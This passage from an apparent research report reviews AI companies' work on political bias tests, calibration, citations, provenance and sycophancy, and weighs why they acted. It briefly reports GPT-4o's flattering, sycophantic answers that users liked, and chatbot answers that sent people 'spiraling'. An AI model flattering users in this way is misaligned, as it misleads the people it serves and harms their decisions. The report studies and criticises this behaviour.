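Companies have published more about political bias than about citations. Outside researchers measured the bias first. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) introduced a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five phrasings per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. Emotionally loaded questions still produced moderate bias, and loaded liberal ones had the largest effect.

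OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, for example, the rate could be as high as 10%.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test that anyone can run. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Republican health policy and one for an essay defending the Democrats'. A model scores well if it gives both the same depth and quality of argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample, and two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's.

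This test is close to the flip test that Forethought proposed in its designs six weeks later. Anthropic had reported a manual version for each new model since February 2025. The test covers mainly American politics and examines only one answer at a time. Anthropic also ran some models with their usual standing instructions and others without them. OpenAI's test leaves out web search, so it can't detect a model that picks its sources from one side.

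On calibration, OpenAI measured how often its models answer short factual questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. Without web access, its older small model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. It declined about half the questions and gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini. These results don't show whether claims a model calls "80% likely" are true 80% of the time.

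### Needs met and unmet

The table compares these products and tests with the needs that the funders named. The last column lists what is missing from the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI documents discussed here. An omission is weak evidence that a company hasn't built something, because these documents mostly describe how models behave, and a company could easily sell a negotiation aid without mentioning it there. The documents contain even less information about Google's products. Searching everything the companies have published and finding nothing would also prove little, since they test many products privately.

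| Need | What companies did | Kind | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited research | Gemini Deep Research (2024) and OpenAI's Deep Research (2025) | Purpose-built tools | A company's own score for whether cited pages support the claims |
| Fact-checking | Assistants that search the web; X's AI note writer | By-product; purpose-built tool | A checker that works on any web page |
| Calibration | OpenAI's tests of declining to answer (2025) | Measurement | A score for stated probabilities |
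| Resistance to sycophancy | Tests and training at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Measurement, then training | Evidence that users decide better |
| Political even-handedness | Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic (2025) | Measurement | A test of which sources a model picks |
| Group deliberation | Google DeepMind's experiments with the Habermas Machine | Purpose-built tool, for research | A product that a ministry could use |
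| Negotiation | Nothing in these documents | None | Any aid for the parties or a mediator |
| Provenance | Anthropic's Citations feature for developers (2025) | Purpose-built tool | A tracer that follows a source back to its own sources |

Anthropic's Citations feature links a model's statement to the exact passage in a document, as Onweller and colleagues describe. This is the first step of a provenance tracer. With it, the ministry could find the industry report that contains the 60% figure, but not the survey of forty customers behind that figure.

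After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it was "exploring" ways to bring democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour. It also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, according to its *Intellectual freedom by design*. These efforts help OpenAI decide how its product should behave, rather than helping groups of citizens deliberate and settle questions of their own.

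### Anthropic pays experts to improve Claude's reasoning

In October 2026 Anthropic advertised a Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship for work on questions whose answers nobody can check, the area AI companies were expected to neglect most. Crawford (2026) passed the notice on to law professors in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*. The fellowship is for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, who will work at the company from 12 January to 8 May 2027. They will write hard test cases, build environments for training Claude on questions that need judgement, and use Claude on open problems in their own fields. A policy scholar, for example, might write cost-benefit exercises with a marking scheme.

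Anthropic offers $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, or about $6,000 to $10,000 a week. FLF paid its fellows $2,100 to $4,200 a week, and Anthropic's ordinary research fellows receive $3,850, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

The fellowship counts against the claim that companies improve only what they can easily measure, since it pays people to find ways to measure judgement. It isn't a tool for human reasoning, because the fellows will work mainly on how well Claude reasons. The programme also hasn't started, so it is evidence only of what Anthropic wants to achieve.

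Outside the AI companies, MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* also offers projects on building datasets and testing training methods for conceptual reasoning. Redwood Research is a nonprofit, so it can publish a good dataset but can't decide whether a company trains on it. Anthropic's fellows will be much closer to that decision.

### Why the companies acted

Customer demand is the simplest explanation for why companies built research assistants. Professionals pay for reports with sources, and they may have wanted long, well-linked reports more than accurate ones, because a buyer sees the links at once but finds the errors only by checking. Demand explains the work to reduce sycophancy less well, since the users who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it. But OpenAI later said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, so it may have concluded that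 customers tire of flattery.

The timing suggests that OpenAI acted out of embarrassment. Before April 2025 it had research on related problems but no launch test for sycophancy, and four months after the public complaints it was training against sycophancy. Attention continued in the meantime, with Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode following a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". xAI also published its safety report for Grok 4 only after criticism. But embarrassment can't explain why Anthropic tested for sycophancy in 2022, when it had no public product. Staff conviction is a better explanation in that case, though a company that expects to sell a chatbot also has a business reason to find its faults early.

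Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration's new procurement rules were forcing AI companies to deal with complaints of political bias, and that Anthropic faced especially strong criticism. The government is a large customer, so companies had both commercial and reputational reasons to respond. However, Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the pressure of 2025 better explains why it publicized this work than why it did the work.

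Outside benchmarks shaped what companies reported. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 uses public tests of factual accuracy and of whether the model declines unanswerable questions, and xAI adapted an outside test of honesty. These examples show that companies will use a convenient test, but not that they would have ignored such faults without one. A bad score also does not always change a company's decision, as with xAI's Grok 4.1.

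Launch records would help to separate these motives. If a company held back a model for scoring badly on sycophancy even though users preferred it, short-run customer demand couldn't be the reason. If its staff had proposed the test before any complaints, embarrassment would be an unlikely reason too. Companies rarely publish such records, but outside evaluators could run an experiment. They could test the leading assistants for 30 faults, randomly divided into three groups of ten. They would publish the results for the first group, send those for the second privately to the companies, and keep the third secret. A year later they would test again. If only the published faults had improved faster than the secret ones, publicity would be the likely cause. If the privately reported faults had improved as much as the published ones, the companies had mainly lacked the information, and a funder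 could get improvements by paying for tests and reporting the results privately.
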